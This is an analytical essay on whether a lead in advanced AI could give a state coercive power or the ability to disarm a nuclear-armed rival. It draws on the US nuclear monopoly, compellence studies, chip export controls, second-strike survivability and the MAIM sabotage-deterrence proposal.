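The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, and for most of this time it had few aircraft modified to carry them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

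American leaders rarely made explicit atomic threats, but they hoped the bomb would give them leverage in negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the Soviets to be more accommodating about Eastern Europe. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, conceded nothing of importance. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, under a plan that would have subjected the Soviet Union to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviets refused. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

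The United States did better when it was trying to keep something it already had. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The Soviets did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949. Many American officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. The airlift explains the end of the blockade at least as well, though fear of the bomb may help explain why Stalin did not attack the supply planes. The Soviet Union also withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

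Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, by forcing a settlement or by attacking. The government rejected preventive war partly because it could not be sure of winning. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe after an atomic attack, and the United States would then have had to fight a long war to recover it. Officials also thought the American public would be repelled by an unprovoked attack. There seemed to be little hurry, because most predictions put the first Soviet bomb years later than it came.

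The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that American interest in preventive war was far more widespread than people later remembered. It grew after the Soviet nuclear test of August 1949, when the American advantage began to look temporary. This suggests that a state leading in AI may show restraint at first but not once it expects to lose its lead.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

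A single case can't show how much superiority helps in general. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined many cases and concluded that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor tools of compellence. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, uses a data set of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in each of which a state demanded a change from another state and threatened force if it refused.

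States with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20 per cent of their attempts and states without them in 32 per cent, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. These percentages are fragile because the nuclear states succeeded only ten times in total. Five more successes would have raised their overall rate to about 30 per cent.

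Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that a state that wants a city or a province gains little by destroying it with a nuclear weapon. Using the weapon for such a limited aim would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, so the target doubts the threat. Argentina, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and British demands that it leave achieved nothing until British troops landed. A nuclear threat is more believable when a state is defending its own survival, because it has much more at stake.

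Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do. The coalition's superiority won the war, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the threat that preceded it as a failure, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive it out. A leader in AI might likewise have to fight for what it wanted, which would be much riskier against a nuclear power.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that a state with more nuclear weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run greater risks and more likely to prevail. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, he reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

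The two sides define success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when the target met an explicit demand without a major war, while Kroenig counts one when a state came out ahead in a crisis. *Standoffs* points out that about 85 per cent of the cases in the crisis data set Kroenig drew on contain no coercive threat. For example, the data set records a Soviet defeat in the Congo in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages and Moscow only protested.

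Kroenig's result also depends on statistical choices. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed it and found that it disappeared under other reasonable choices, and that the ability to launch a second strike mattered more than the size of the arsenal. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have also drawn criticism. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* objected that their findings may depend on which state they label the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis.

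Success rates can also hide the effect of power, because strong states may demand more. If a weak state demands fishing rights and a strong one demands a province, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are identical even though the strong state gains far more.

Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that selection effects mislead both camps in the debate over nuclear compellence. A state that can see it is outmatched usually gives way or avoids the dispute before anyone makes a threat. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, so superiority appears to have little effect. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has no chance to avoid it, so a large nuclear advantage should help. An earlier version of the paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024), put the overall success rate of nuclear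 compellence at 30 per cent.

Their argument is the most relevant to AI, because a sudden jump in capability could create this kind of surprise. A follower that entered a dispute on roughly equal terms might find itself outmatched halfway through. But it would give way only if it recognised this, and AI capabilities are much harder to observe than an atomic explosion.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways, several of which favour the leader. Better armies and robots could seize a disputed island without destroying it, and a cyberattack could shut down a port for a week and then let it reopen. The leader could therefore make limited threats and carry them out without unacceptable losses, which nuclear powers have found very difficult. AI would also give the leader new income with which to reward cooperation, whereas the bomb gave the United States none.

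The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the American nuclear monopoly, but China already has hundreds. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to how much AI could achieve in small disputes, but it gives little reason to expect a nuclear-armed rival to surrender its independence.

### Chip export controls

The United States already uses one technological lead against China. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, which American companies such as Nvidia design and Chinese companies cannot yet match. The main purpose is to deny China good chips so that it can train and run less AI. The controls are an attempt to lengthen the window described in the previous section.

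Washington has applied its chip export controls inconsistently. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* reports that the Trump administration announced a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed sales again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December approved sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese links. Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. Both chip totals come from a congressional report described in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*.

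Chinese companies have also rented remote access to chips they could not buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote use of foreign data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

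In November 2026, four years after the first controls, the United States moved to restrict the rentals. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

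The controls have not stopped China from building models close to the best American ones. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an assumed lead of more than a year. Epoch AI estimates four months, but either figure is disappointing if the aim was a lasting lead in model quality. But China might have caught up sooner without the controls. They also limit how many copies of a model it can run, which matters a great deal if AI is to do the work of millions of people. The size of the licence requests, and the trouble Chinese companies have taken to rent chips abroad, suggest that they are short of computing power.

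Chips have been even weaker as a means of compellence. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again, China's internet regulator told Chinese companies not to buy it. The American commerce secretary said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The United States was therefore using its chips partly to regain a supply that China had restricted, in a trade where each state had something the other needed.

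Using this leverage also weakens it. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the restrictions eliminated Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and led Chinese companies to work harder on their own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is still behind Nvidia's best, but Chinese customers increasingly find it good enough. American officials approved the H200 partly because they hoped sales would slow this push for independence. They must choose between selling chips that strengthen Chinese AI now and withholding them, which gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to catch up.

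## Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

The leader would have a strategic monopoly only if advanced AI took away its rivals' ability to launch a second strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this could become possible in the mid-2030s because AI could make the necessary sensors and weapons much cheaper.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that however good AI becomes, it is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment mostly agree, but they worry more about a very fast intelligence explosion. They make their case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*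 (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026).

### What a second strike rests on

Nuclear states usually keep several kinds of launcher, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Silos are the easiest to find because they never move. Only a near-direct hit will destroy one, but modern missiles are accurate enough for that. A state can therefore best protect its silo-based missiles by launching them before the enemy's warheads land, a practice called launch on warning.

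Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not, partly because Americans would object to nuclear missiles on their highways. Submarines are the hardest launchers to find, and Britain relies on them entirely. Bombers can take off at short notice. All these forces need a command system that detects an attack, lets leaders decide on a response and carries their orders to the crews.

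Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear forces a "splendid first strike". Pimpale lists six things the attacker must do at the same time: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks all six are physically possible and that cost has been the main obstacle. He thinks the taboo might weaken because very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

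Such an attack would work best in peacetime and without warning. Most submarines would be in port, bombers on their airfields and mobile launchers in their garrisons, so the attacker would only have to find a few submarines at sea. Pimpale calculates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

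A state can remove much of this danger by keeping more of its weapons on patrol, which takes money and crews but no advanced AI. Fearon argues only that "well-postured" forces are survivable, so he and Pimpale disagree less than they seem to about a state that leaves its launchers parked.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. Low-frequency sound travels much further, but the ocean distorts it and adds a lot of noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

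AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors. These might include sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale adds satellites with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and could detect submarines to a depth of about 200 metres.

Radar can detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions and only if the submarine is moving, while LiDAR needs clear weather. A sighting also goes out of date quickly, and an attacker that knows only roughly where a submarine is must use many warheads to cover a large area of ocean. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously. Today's drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position, and they would have to search tens of millions of square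 miles of ocean.

The cheapest countermeasure is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine, which gives the attacker another target to follow. A state can also keep its submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do, so that its navy can protect them and remove enemy sensors. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the nuclear powers could even put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

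A nuclear power can leave its submarines exposed for years, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never became confident that it could destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once, and a single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

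### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable to AI than submarines are. The United States likely collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to finding a particular type of truck in millions of images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign intelligence agencies good pictures for training their systems. Radar satellites also work at night and in cloudy weather, when launchers would otherwise be safest to move.

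The difficulty for the attacker is the delay between seeing a launcher and hitting it. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search. Continuous satellite tracking would also narrow it, provided the incoming weapon could still change course.

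Netting over roads and decoy trucks are among the cheapest countermeasures. If a state has 100 launchers and 400 decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart from them, the attacker must destroy all 500 vehicles. This would be especially hard for China as the attacker, because it has only about 600 warheads, according to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the attacker's satellites to create gaps in their coverage.

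Fearon points out that even a superintelligent AI cannot predict a truly random choice. If a crew chooses its next hiding place by tossing a coin, the attacker has to see where it goes. The follower can also use AI to design better decoys and plant false signals. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and make forces harder to find. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be computationally impossible. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Even if combining the data is possible, the follower's forces can be safe as long as adding decoys stays easier than identifying them.

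### Disabling command systems

An attacker might not have to destroy every weapon if it could prevent anyone from ordering their use. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a state's warning systems outright. But he thinks it could confuse or delay them, or make leaders distrust them, by using the kind of flaw-finding that Anthropic's Mythos model has demonstrated.

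Much of a nuclear force is out of a hacker's reach. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are not networked and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. The communications that must stay connected use separate networks with different software and radio frequencies, and states can add printed codes known only to the sender and receiver. A hacker would also have to stay inside these networks undetected for a long time, since discovery could start a war.

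Even a successful cyberattack would block communications in the rival's nuclear command system only temporarily. Fearon concludes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

The simplest countermeasure to an attack that cuts off a country's leadership is an order written in advance. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Such arrangements make cutting off the leadership much less useful. But a submarine commander may need hours or days to be sure that Britain has been destroyed, and an attacker could use that time.

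### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence has about 30 minutes to detect a launch, predict the missile's path and hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, and their chances were independent, it would stop about 96 per cent of those it fired at, but it would run out of interceptors after 11.

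Decoys make missile defense much harder. In space, a light decoy travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, and interceptors that cannot tell them apart must attack both. An interceptor can avoid this problem by hitting the rocket while its engines are still burning, before it releases any warheads or decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by, and most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18, a North Korean missile. It would need many times more for a modern missile that burns faster.

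Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, they could stop about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one place, and far fewer modern ones. That might be enough to stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, which is the role Pimpale gives missile defence, but it would not protect the United States from a full Russian attack.

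The follower can respond by adding decoys, firing many missiles from the same area, or using hypersonic missiles that change course in flight. It can also deliver bombs without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances to a coastal target. A government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country in advance. Fearon compares this with drug smuggling, which governments have failed to stop despite great effort. Better AI would help border guards too, but they would have to find every bomb.

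### The chance of complete success

A calculation shows how demanding these tasks are in combination. Suppose the follower has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the leader's attack has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. On average, 15 launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, the leader would need a probability of about 0.9997 of destroying each one, which means missing no more than about one in 2,850.

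Missile defence helps the attacker a great deal, but not enough. If it stops 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, each of the 300 launchers has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of getting a warhead through. The chance that no warhead gets through is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. If each launcher carried three warheads instead of one, that chance would be less than 2 per cent.

These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But the launchers share bases, software and a command system, so one failure could affect many of them. In the extreme case, the leader finds a single weakness that gives it a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. An average of 15 launchers still survive, but the chance of complete success is far higher than the one in five million under independence.

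A break in command is the most important example, because launchers that survive but receive no orders may not fire. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even a few minutes or hours of confusion would let the attacker hunt down the remaining forces, so the attacker would no longer have to destroy everything at once. In the table, a second attack before any retaliation is assumed to destroy 95 per cent of the launchers that survive the first.

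| Launchers | Attacks before retaliation | Share of warheads stopped by defences | Chance that no warhead arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | none | 1 in 5 million |
| 300 | 1 | 90% | 22% |
| 300 | 2 | none | 47% |
| 300 | 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 20 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

The 93 per cent is probably too high. Launchers that survive the first attack are likely to be the best hidden, so the second attack would do worse. It would also come too late if the surviving crews had orders to fire when they lost contact with their government. Correlated failures can also hurt the attacker. A new kind of decoy that fools the leader's software once may fool it everywhere, and most of the 300 launchers could survive.

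The last row of the table suggests that small arsenals are much more vulnerable. A state leading in AI could have a good chance of disarming a rival with 20 launchers but little hope of disarming Russia or China. It might still hesitate to attack the smaller rival. North Korea, for example, could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional weapons alone.

### How much retaliation a leader would accept

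The calculation so far counts one arriving warhead as a failure, but governments might accept some losses. With 300 launchers, a single attack and defences that stop 90 per cent, the chance that no more than two warheads arrive is about 81 per cent. A leader willing to lose two cities would therefore have much better odds of success than one unwilling to lose any.

Strategists have disagreed for decades about the value of a first strike that would leave a rival with some nuclear weapons. Most academics who study the question think that relative numbers of weapons hardly matter once a rival can destroy some cities, so making a first strike 95 per cent effective instead of 80 achieves little and frightens the other side. The opposing view, called damage limitation, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. American policy has long been to target an enemy's nuclear forces for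 this reason. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question and hard to answer in advance.

Whether a state with an AI lead would attack a nuclear-armed rival probably depends on what it stands to gain. A government that expected a nuclear war to start within hours might attack first in the hope of losing fewer cities. A government seems much less likely to accept the loss of two of its cities to close a rival's AI programme or win better trade terms. Being able to limit the damage from a nuclear war could therefore matter in a crisis, but it would do little to help a state exploit an AI lead in peacetime.

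Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A follower with 15 surviving launchers would be badly outmatched in a conventional war but could still compete in a nuclear crisis. If its survival were at stake, it might accept more risk than the leader would.

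### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise an extra weapon with what the other side spends to build it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a defender goes bankrupt trying to keep up. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the rival could not keep up.

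He thinks such savings are possible because aerospace companies spend so much on office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do most of this work. It could also make components cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is the cost of design and testing, spread over a small number of units. The savings might be larger for military equipment, because it requires more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

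Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which is a large saving but less than his example requires. In the example, the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a factor of 100. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile it is meant to stop.

The companies' accounts suggest a smaller saving. If AI made all research, development, administration and sales free, costs would fall to 31 to 51 per cent of today's total, a two- to threefold reduction. Any further saving would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Mass production would lower the cost of each unit, but it would also spread the cost of design over so many units that automating design would save little on each one. For 100,000 interceptors, most of the money would go on building them and launching them into orbit.

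Decoys are a further problem for the leader. If, for illustration, an interceptor cost $100,000 and a convincing decoy cost $10,000, the leader would spend ten times as much to destroy each decoy as the rival spent to build it. Interceptors can avoid this problem by hitting rockets before they release their decoys, but the leader must then also pay for thousands of other interceptors that are out of range.

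The cost argument is stronger for finding weapons than for shooting them down. A radar satellite can look for many launchers at once, so the leader doesn't have to buy another satellite each time the follower buys another mobile launcher. If AI made satellites much cheaper, mobile launchers could lose much of their protection. The follower would then have to rely more on decoys, tunnels and submarines.

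Pimpale also assumes that only the leader's costs fall, which is doubtful in the case of China. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build a disarming force after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless that lead grew, China would spend most of the building period with AI as good as the leader had at the start, and could use it to make cheaper missiles and better decoys. His argument is much stronger in the case of Russia, which has no significant AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, while Russia's deterrent would give Russia time it could not use well without good AI.

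### Whether the follower could adapt in time

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns better AI into military advantage and how fast other states protect their forces. If the leader is faster, those states are vulnerable for a time, even when good countermeasures exist.

Nuclear forces change slowly. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, they doubt that states can protect existing systems against every weakness AI might find. They recommend preparing many ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, although they accept that this could start a dangerous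 arms race.

But the follower can respond in far less time than it takes to build a new submarine, by putting nets over roads, building decoy trucks, sending more crews on patrol and writing new standing orders. The leader would have to build its satellites and interceptors in the open. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years. The first satellite of a planned American radar network is due to launch in 2028.

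Improvements that the follower cannot detect are more dangerous. If the leader used better software to find launchers in data it had already collected, the follower might not know that its launchers had become visible. Secret access to command networks would be equally hard to notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about a very fast intelligence explosion, which could bring several such improvements at once. They still expect some obstacles, because armed forces would have to test the new methods and change their plans, and leaders would have to be willing to use them.

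The cheap countermeasures are most useful if the state that is behind in AI adopts them early, because it may never see evidence of its rival's breakthrough.

### Why the leader could not test the strike

The leading state can test parts of a disarming strike. It can fire interceptors at its own missiles, practise following a rival's submarines, and check some of its tracking by watching which submarines return to port. But it cannot test the whole attack, in which thousands of steps have to work within minutes against an enemy trying to prevent them. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the probability that such an attack would succeed.

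In the 300-launcher example, the leader would need roughly 8,500 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its attack had the required reliability of about 0.9997 per launcher. The tests would have to resemble a real attack, including decoys that the follower had never used and would not reveal in peacetime.

Cyberweapons are even harder to test. If the leader tried one on the follower's actual command network, the follower might think an attack had begun. The leader could practise on a copy of the network, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the leader knew about the real one, whose design is a closely guarded secret.

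AI could improve the simulations, and some leaders might believe them. But a president would have to risk the country's cities on a prediction that nobody had been able to check. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon was. The system would also have to rule out any undetected deception.

This uncertainty makes it difficult to use the capability as a threat. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale compares a secret programme with a public one. Secrecy prevents the rival from preparing, but the leader gains nothing unless it attacks. If the leader announces the capability, the rival might surrender without a war but will also start working on countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the leader's better AI would let it answer those countermeasures faster than the rival could devise new ones. However, the rival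 only has to preserve enough doubt to make an attack look too risky.

### Why doubt is dangerous even if the strike would fail

Doubt about whether a strike would work discourages the leader from trying one. But the follower is also unsure and may fear a strike that would in fact fail. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not their beliefs are correct.

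A state that is behind in AI and fears being disarmed might build more warheads, let junior officers authorise a launch, or rely on systems that retaliate automatically. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures could preserve deterrence but greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The weaker state might even consider a preventive attack. Pimpale expects these pressures to begin before anyone has built the weapons that the state fears.

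Fearon considers a carefully planned first strike unlikely. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. If the follower expects to lose most of its launchers in a first strike, it has a reason to fire them early. The leader knows this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner. The leader could attack if it thinks that would be less terrible than being attacked first, even if neither government wants a war and the strike wouldn't work perfectly.

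Shorter decision times also make mistakes more likely. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. A government that believed its missiles might be destroyed within ten minutes would have less time to make such a judgement, and could no longer assume that a real attack would appear to involve many missiles.

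Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and to keep channels open for talking to rivals in a crisis. They also want officials to be careful about claiming that the first country to build advanced AI will gain a wonder weapon, because rivals may believe it.

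## Can a weaker state deter the leader by threatening to sabotage its AI projects?

A follower that worries a superintelligent rival could disarm its nuclear forces could sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeds, or threaten to. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

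### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from two fears. A rival that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI could threaten every state, including those with no part in the project. A promise of good intentions addresses only the first fear, and only weakly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of losing control would give even the leader's allies reason for grave concern.

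The follower's options form an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The follower begins by spying on the project. It could then covertly interfere with a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model. The more severe steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leader a chance to back down before the next one.

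MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence works by punishment, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The weaker state doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, but it needs to be able to reach the project in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage. They also recommend ways to make it more stable, including inspections, data centres built far from cities, and talks about which projects would provoke an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no government believes that a rival is close to superintelligence, or perhaps some sabotage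 has stayed secret. The first explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that MAIM describes a possible future better than the present.

### Three claims and two conclusions

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the follower.

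1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI.
2. If China expects this, it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The first conclusion is a prediction that the United States will not develop ASI on its own. The second is a recommendation to pursue what seems the safest likely path, in which both countries advance slowly together with the threat of sabotage still in place. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make ASI safe, and how one values a future shared with China.

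He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent if the earlier ones hold, so the probability that all of them hold is about 25 per cent. This figure may understate how well threats can deter, because the second claim requires an actual attack. If Washington expected China to attack, and expected to back down itself afterwards, it might never start the race, and deterrence would have worked without any sabotage.

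The first claim depends on the previous section's question, because China has much less reason to attack American data centres if it trusts its nuclear deterrent to survive American ASI. Sabotage makes most sense if an intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If progress is slower, China can keep up and has little to fear, and if it is extremely fast, the race may be over before China notices. Even at that intermediate speed, Delaney notes, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they may react late.

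Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage than China. Russia has little hope of catching up in AI, so sabotage is one of the few ways it could affect the outcome.

### Can the follower see the project?

To threaten a project, the follower must know that it exists and how advanced it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the follower would know this. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but they reveal little about a new algorithm or a cheaper way to train. Progress may come in bursts that outpace spies' reports, and the work may be spread across dozens of sites. Spying could also cause a crisis, because a spy with enough access to judge how capable a rival's model is may also be able to steal it.

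Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as his example. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek had spent much less on computing than its American competitors, so counting Chinese chips would have given little warning.

American spies might overlook a powerful new design in a Chinese laboratory, or they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. If dangerous projects are rare, even a good intelligence service would often raise false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a rival's 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that the service flags 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, 9.5 of its 14 alarms would be false.

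The follower might have reason to attack anyway. Let p be the chance that a flagged project would give the rival dominance, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the loss from being dominated, and W the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

psL > W.

If L is 100, s is one half and W is 10, the follower should attack whenever p is above 0.2. After an alarm in the example, p is about 0.32 if every real bid would succeed. The follower would therefore attack, and about two times out of three it would hit a harmless project.

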